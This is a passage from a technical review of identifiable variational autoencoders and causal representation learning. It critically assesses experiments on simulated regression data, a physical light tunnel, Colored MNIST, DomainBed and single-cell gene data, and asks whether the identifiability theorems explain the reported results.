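Neither study tests iCaRL's pairwise rule for finding causes. The regression test has only one cause, so the rule can't find it. In the second study, both variables are causes, and the task ends once the model has recovered them. A more demanding test would have included the graphs in which the rule selects the wrong variables.

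### A partial replication

In the self-published report *Non-factorised identifiable variational autoencoders for causal discovery and out-of-distribution generalisation*, Alexandru repeated part of the regression study with the same noise levels. The recovered variables had MCCs above 0.9. Alexandru then passed them to the Peter-Clark algorithm, which uses conditional independence tests to infer a causal graph. The graphs differed between networks trained identically. Some had edges pointing in both directions, and in one, every variable caused every other variable and itself.

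The MCC is less impressive than it looks, because X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.58 across the two training environments combined. A model that recovered X₂ twice and missed X₁ entirely would still score 0.79 on that data.

The unstable graphs are not clear evidence against NF-iVAE, because the experiment's design would cause problems even with the true variables. The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ implies the same conditional independences as its reverse, so conditional independence tests can't determine the direction of the arrows. Since Y equals X₁, the tests also can't determine which of the two is connected to X₂. A replication with noise on Y would be more informative.

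Alexandru also tried dSprites, a set of images of white shapes with known size, position and orientation. Training did not converge, probably because of an error in adapting the code. Another practical problem was that the running time of iCaRL's conditional independence test grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times more data would take about a thousand times longer.

### A physical experiment with known inputs

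Simulated data usually follow the assumptions of the method under test. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) provides a more independent check by using a real optical device. Causal representation learning is the broader field concerned with recovering latent variables and the causal relations between them.

The device is a "light tunnel", a long chamber with a light source at one end and a camera that photographs the light after it passes through two rotating polarising filters. The experimenters control five inputs, which serve as the latent variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the two filters. Besides the images, the device records light intensity at several positions, the current that the light source draws, and a noisy measurement of each angle.

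The physics is simple. Pixel values are roughly proportional to the brightness of the light, except in the overexposed centre of the image. The filters multiply the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ accounts for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles. However, reflections from the filters' frames form a halo at the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images. Gamella and colleagues confirmed this by training an ordinary supervised network, which could recover all five inputs from new images.

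The noise is more complicated than in most simulations. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add their own noise. The filter angles affect the strength of this noise, so it is not simply an independent term added to a clean image.

Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator. A small neural network generates the images, and physical formulas generate the sensor readings from the same five inputs. If a method works on the simulated data but not on the real data, it probably fails because of how the real device turns inputs into observations.

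The researchers tested three methods, each from a different branch of the field. They first repeated tests from the original papers to check their code and searched widely for good training settings.

| Method | Measure | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL | Errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² with the correct input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
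| CITRIS | Largest R² with a wrong input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

R² is the share of one variable's variation that another can predict. Results for the third method, Multiview CRL, appear only in plots.

Contrastive CRL assumes that the latent variables influence one another linearly, with Gaussian noise, and that each environment comes from an intervention on a single variable. Gamella and colleagues chose the inputs to satisfy these assumptions. They collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one without an intervention and five in which they shifted the mean of a single input, a different one each time. The method worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where five training runs gave very different causal graphs.

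Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the images. This is plausible, since noise can obscure the effects of interventions, which the method has to detect. But the simulated images may differ from the real ones in other ways, because a small network cannot reproduce every detail. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the conclusion more directly.

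**Multiview CRL** uses several sets of measurements, called views, and tries to recover the inputs that two views share. It recovered the three colours from the images combined with the readings of the current and the first light sensors. It failed to recover either angle from the images combined with that angle's sensor, although the sensor measures the angle almost perfectly. The part of the model that processes the images had not learned to extract the angles, even though a supervised network with the same architecture could extract them.

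The scores for this method are also harder to interpret because the inputs in this experiment influence one another, so a model can partly predict an input that it has not recovered. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, recovering one perfectly gives an R² of 0.64 for the other. The MCC has the same weakness. Gamella and colleagues corrected their original description of R² in an erratum.

CITRIS uses sequences of observations and a record of which input the experimenters changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data, so noise cannot be the main explanation. The original version selects its model partly with a measure that requires the true latent variables. Gamella and colleagues left this measure out because those variables are unknown in real applications. They could not determine why the method failed.

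### What the light tunnel implies for exponential-family methods

Gamella and colleagues did not test iVAE, iCaRL or LaCIM. Of the three methods they tested, Contrastive CRL is the most similar to these. Its latent variables are jointly Gaussian in each environment and so follow an exponential-family distribution, but they can depend on one another. It also relies on interventions on single variables, which iVAE doesn't need. Multiview CRL allows almost any smooth distribution, and CITRIS relies on changes over time and known interventions, so their failures provide little evidence about exponential-family priors.

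The experiment is more relevant to the assumptions about noise and mixing. iVAE's theorem requires noise that is independent of the latent variables, and even in this simple device the noise depends on them. iVAE might still work on the real images, since LaCIM recovered some information about the latent variables in a simulation where the noise also depended on them. But Contrastive CRL's drop from 0.891 to 0.285 shows that good results on clean simulated images may not carry over to real ones.

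The six environments that Gamella and colleagues collected for Contrastive CRL would not be a fair test of iVAE. The inputs depend on one another, which violates iVAE's assumption of independence, and the interventions shift only their means, which is not enough for iVAE to separate Gaussian variables. The experimenters can draw the inputs from any distribution, so they could run a fair test on the same device. They would need to draw the five inputs independently and vary both their means and their variances across at least 11 environments.

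## Tests on image and biological data whose hidden variables are unknown

The true latent variables behind photographs and living cells are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, most often accuracy in an environment that was not in the training data. If a classifier trained in two countries works equally well in a third, it probably doesn't depend much on anything that differs among the three. But it may still use a spurious feature that stayed the same, such as pasture that looks similar in all three countries.

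Researchers also check whether repeated training runs recover the same latent variables, although similar networks can all make the same mistake. Neither kind of evidence can establish that a model has found the true causes.

### iCaRL on coloured digits and clothes

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75 per cent accurate. The colour matches the label, right or wrong, in 80 per cent of the images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment. A second dataset, Colored Fashion MNIST, uses the same proportions, but the task is to tell footwear from clothing.

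Unlike in iCaRL's regression test, the spurious feature here improves training accuracy. Across the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time and shape 75 per cent. When they disagree, colour is right about 1.9 times as often as shape, so a learner that minimises training error should always follow colour. Such a learner would be right for 85 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training on the digits came very close to both figures.

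The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Digits, training | Digits, test | Fashion, training | Fashion, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.88 | 10.45 | 83.17 | 22.46 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59.27 | 62.75 | 75.01 | 55.25 |
| Game with a fixed representation | 63.37 | 59.91 | 62.31 | 69.25 |
| Game with a learned representation | 63.97 | 49.06 | 68.96 | 70.19 |
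| iCaRL | 70.56 | 68.75 | 74.96 | 73.61 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 71.81 | 71.36 | 74.79 | 74.67 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The drop in accuracy from training to test gives a rough measure of how much a classifier relies on colour. The accuracy of predicting from colour alone falls by 75 points, so a classifier that followed colour for a share w of the images and shape for the rest would lose 75w points. On the digits, the classifier trained in the ordinary way loses 74.4 points, which corresponds to a share of 99 per cent. iCaRL loses 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 2 per cent. Part of iCaRL's drop is probably ordinary overfitting, since the classifier trained on grey images also loses 0.5 points.

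The scores are good evidence that iCaRL's predictor largely ignores colour. But only colour changes between the environments, so the scores don't measure whether the model separated other latent variables, such as slant and stroke thickness.

Lu and colleagues also changed one latent variable at a time and decoded the results into images. Changing a variable that iCaRL had selected as a cause altered the shape of an 8 and a 3 but not their colour, while changing a rejected variable altered only the colour. The check is informative here because the researchers know which feature is spurious.

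They then compared the latent variables learned in different training runs. Those of iCaRL's model, NF-iVAE, had a much higher MCC between runs than those of a plain variational autoencoder, iVAE or ICE-BeeM. However, NF-iVAE's encoder receives the label and the environment, which are the same in every run. If the two labels were equally common and shifted the mean of a latent variable by four standard deviations, that variable would have a correlation of 0.8 between two runs that shared only the label.

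### Why the theorem does not explain these results

Colored MNIST has two labels and two training environments, which make four label–environment pairs. Lu and colleagues used ten latent variables with two statistics each, so their theorem requires at least 21 pairs. Their network for representing dependence has 45 outputs, which raises the requirement to 66.

More training environments of the same kind would not help. The mix of digit shapes is the same in all of them, so the two labels alone provide too little variation for L to be invertible. Colour also violates the theorem's assumptions, because it takes only two values and the theorem requires latent variables with a density.

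A likelier explanation is that the task needs only a small part of what the theorem guarantees. The predictor has to keep colour apart from shape, so block identifiability of the shape variables would be enough. Colour is also easy to isolate, because it determines which of the image's two colour channels contains the digit. A decoder that gets the colour wrong therefore reconstructs the whole digit in the wrong channel. Wang and colleagues, who tested causal balancing on the same dataset, also suggest that a small variational autoencoder can learn colour relatively easily.

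The architecture may contribute too. The encoder compresses each image into ten numbers, and training may favour simple solutions in which one of those numbers represents colour. One way to test this would be to replace NF-iVAE with a plain variational autoencoder and see whether accuracy falls. Lu and colleagues did this in their regression test, where the error rose about fortyfold, but their accuracy results for the coloured images include no such comparison. (They also list 50 inputs for the classifier on these images, although the model has only ten latent variables. This may be a misprint.)

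Model selection can also greatly affect results on this dataset. Wang and colleagues report that invariant risk minimization scored 10.2 per cent in the reversed environment when researchers chose its settings using data from the training environments, and 58.5 per cent when they used data from the test environment. Models that use colour are more accurate in the training environments, so selecting by that accuracy favours the wrong models. Lu and colleagues did not use the test environment for validation, but they followed the settings of an earlier paper on invariant risk minimization games that used the same datasets, so knowledge of the benchmark could still have influenced their results indirectly.

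### iCaRL on photographs

VLCS is a more realistic benchmark, with 10,729 photographs in five classes. Its four environments are the existing photo collections VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Lu and colleagues trained on three collections, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of test collection. They selected settings using only data from the training environments.

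iCaRL reached 81.8 per cent, compared with 77.4 for ordinary training, 78.1 for invariant risk minimization and 78.4 for LaCIM. The best of the other methods scored 78.7. An average gain of 4.4 points over ordinary training is large for this benchmark. In the results of Wang and colleagues, ordinary training already gets 97.7 per cent on Caltech101, so most of such a gain has to come from the other three collections, at five or six points each.

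The theorem again does not apply. Three training environments and five classes make only 15 pairs, but the model's 50 latent variables, with two statistics each, require at least 101, even without counting any network outputs.

VLCS also has no equivalent of the grey digits, because nobody has a version of the photographs without their spurious features. iCaRL may have done better because it removed such features, or for an unrelated reason, such as learning to reconstruct the photographs as well as classify them. LaCIM also reconstructs its inputs, and Lu and colleagues interpret iCaRL's lead over it as support for a prior that allows dependence. But the two methods also differ in the causal graphs they assume and in how they find the causes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior.

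### Causal balancing on DomainBed

DomainBed is a suite of seven image datasets with shared code and rules for comparing methods. Wang and colleagues used it to test causal balancing, their method of resampling the training data. They combined causal balancing with four training methods: ordinary training, invariant risk minimization, GroupDRO and CORAL. GroupDRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors, and CORAL makes the means and covariances of the learned features similar across environments.

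Balancing raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 66.6 to 68.2 per cent. The table shows the available and required label–environment pairs in each dataset and the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column averages this change over the four training methods.

| Dataset | Labels × training environments | Latent variables in the model | Pairs required | Change, ordinary training | Average change |
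|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 | 4 | +8.6 | +8.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 × 5 = 50 | 16 | 17 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| VLCS | 5 × 3 = 15 | 7 | 15 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| PACS | 7 × 3 = 21 | 10 | 21 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| OfficeHome | 65 × 3 = 195 | 64 | 129 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 × 3 = 30 | 14 | 29 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| DomainNet | 345 × 5 = 1,725 | 64 | 129 | +1.7 | +4.6 |

Nearly three quarters of the overall gain for ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, balancing raises the average accuracy of ordinary training only from 69.1 to 69.6 per cent. Excluding it also shrinks the gain for CORAL, which had the highest average both with and without balancing, from 2.2 points to 0.1. Within Colored MNIST, the improvement comes entirely from the test environment with reversed colours, where the accuracy of ordinary training rises from 10.0 to 37.6 per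 cent, which is still worse than guessing between the two classes.

Every dataset has enough pairs only because Wang and colleagues set the number of latent variables to the most that the pair count allowed, up to 64 for photographs and 16 for small images. The theorem, however, assumes that the model has as many latent variables as the process that generated the data. Seven latent variables are unlikely to capture all the variation between VLCS photographs other than their class.

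Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the loss on VLCS to its having too few labels to identify enough latent variables, and the good results on OfficeHome and DomainNet to their large number of labels. The results give this explanation only limited support. Wang and colleagues cite gains of 1.7 to 7.5 points for the two datasets together, but only DomainNet had gains in that range. OfficeHome gained between 0.3 and 0.9 points, no more than PACS, which has only seven labels.

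The model has 64 latent variables on both datasets, so the extra labels in DomainNet did not allow it to recover more of them. On DomainNet, balancing helped invariant risk minimization and GroupDRO most, raising them from about 34 and 33 per cent to about 41 per cent, which ordinary training reached without balancing. Additional labels also cannot help recover features that depend only on the environment, which may include much of the difference in visual style between OfficeHome's drawings and photographs.

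A version of Colored MNIST with ten classes and ten colours provides better evidence for the label explanation. Ordinary training with balancing reached 69.8 per cent in its test environment, compared with 37.6 per cent in the two-class version. But the number of colours changed along with the number of labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ten-class model across a range of environments with different links between colour and label. Its accuracy stayed almost constant, while the accuracy of a model trained the ordinary way fell steadily. This is more convincing than a test in a single environment, because any substantial reliance on colour would have made accuracy change across the range.

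The benchmark scores are weak evidence for which causal graph is correct. iCaRL assumes that hidden causes produce the label, and causal balancing assumes that the label helps produce the image, yet both beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as confirmation of their graph. Their best results were 86.7 per cent on PACS and 69.6 on OfficeHome, compared with 84.4 and 64.2 for a method that assumes the image causes the label. But the two methods differ in much more than the assumed causal direction. On OfficeHome, CORAL reached 68.7 per cent without any causal graph, so most of the difference there needs no causal explanation.

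These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed showed earlier gains in the field came largely from inconsistent evaluation. That paper introduces a benchmark that standardises networks, data splits and model selection, and adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated and may be too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because those models have already seen similar data.

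### Single cells from different laboratories

Aliee, Kapl and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity*, applied these ideas to single-cell RNA sequencing data, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Measurements of similar cells can differ between laboratories for purely technical reasons, and biologists want to remove these differences without erasing biological ones.

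The inVAE model has two groups of latent variables. The prior of the "invariant" group depends on biological information, and the prior of the "spurious" group depends on the environment. A penalty discourages dependence between the groups. In the main experiment, on human bone marrow, the environment is the site where researchers generated the data, and the biological information is the donor and the cell type. The training data are 15,496 cells of 21 types, from two donors and two sites.

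Aliee and colleagues measured success partly by how well a classifier could predict cell types in two new datasets from other donors and sites. They also used an integration score, which is higher when a model mixes cells from different sites while keeping different cell types apart. The table includes scANVI, an existing model for single-cell data.

| Latent variables used | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new datasets (%) | Integration score |
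|---|---|---|---|
| inVAE, invariant group only | 89.1 | 65.3 | 0.68 |
| inVAE, both groups | 90.9 | 55.7 | 0.61 |
| scANVI | 81.8 | 57.9 | 0.69 |
| iVAE | 81.8 | 56.3 | 0.62 |
| NF-iVAE | 80.9 | 50.7 | 0.61 |

The comparison between the two versions of inVAE is the most informative because it changes only which latent variables the classifier receives. Leaving out the spurious variables lowered the classifier's score by 1.8 points in training but raised it by 9.6 points on the new datasets, as we would expect if those variables contained information specific to the training sites. However, scANVI had a slightly better integration score than inVAE.

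In two-dimensional plots of the cells, only inVAE's invariant group separated the two donors while mixing each donor's cells across sites. But Aliee and colleagues had specified in advance that donor differences were biological, and the invariant prior depends on the donor. The plots therefore show that the model can preserve differences specified as biological, without showing that it can identify which differences are biological.

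The right choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. *scTrilemma* (2026) points out that differences between donors are a nuisance when researchers match cell types across studies, but are the signal when they compare patients. Aliee and colleagues made a different choice in a second experiment, on 155,098 cells from a lung cancer study, where they classed the patient's treatment as technical and the disease as biological.

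In the lung cancer data, as expected from earlier findings, epithelial cells from small cell lung cancer varied between patients, except for a small cluster that was similar in all of them. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the bone marrow plots, because the biological information given to the model did not include the patient's identity. This comparison still checks the model against what biologists already believed, so it can't confirm that the latent variables are the true ones.

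The identifiability theorem does not cover the bone marrow experiment. The spurious variables have Gaussian priors whose means and variances depend only on the site, so the theorem requires at least three sites even for one such variable, but the training data have only two. The theorem also assumes continuous observations with independent added noise, while gene activity is measured in counts. Aliee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with counts and leave open whether the invariant variables' distribution changes as much with the biological information as the theorem requires. They also avoid calling the recovered mechanisms causally invariant without further evidence.

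They chose the model's settings by the variational lower bound on validation data, which may not yield the most accurate latent variables. *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data* trained 288 plain variational autoencoders on simulated data with three clusters. None separated the clusters well, and the quality of the separation did not correlate with the validation loss. Khemakhem and colleagues found a stronger relationship between the bound and the accuracy of the latent variables for iVAE, but their simulations matched its assumptions much more closely than gene counts do.

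### Later biological applications

More recent single-cell models often use experimental interventions as conditions. In *Single-cell disentangled representations for perturbation modeling and treatment effect estimation*, some latent variables have Gaussian priors whose means and variances depend on the cell type and the perturbation applied to the cell. This could make it easier to reach the required number of conditions, since one laboratory can apply many perturbations, but the perturbations would still have to change the latent variables in sufficiently different ways.

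*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that most gene activity does not respond to a given perturbation, so a model can reconstruct the data well while largely ignoring the perturbation's effects. It proposes an extra training term that makes the invariant latent variables of perturbed cells agree with those of untreated cells, so that the model does not rely on the prior alone to separate the invariant variables from the rest.

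*Brain functional network connectivity interpolation characterizes the neuropsychiatric continuum and heterogeneity* also applies iVAE to brain scans, using measurements of how activity in different brain networks varies together and the patient's diagnosis as the auxiliary variable. If both the mean and the variance of each latent variable depend on the diagnosis, iVAE's theorem requires three diagnostic groups for one latent variable and 21 for ten. The researchers trained each model from ten random starting points, which can reveal unstable solutions but cannot make up for having too few diagnostic groups.
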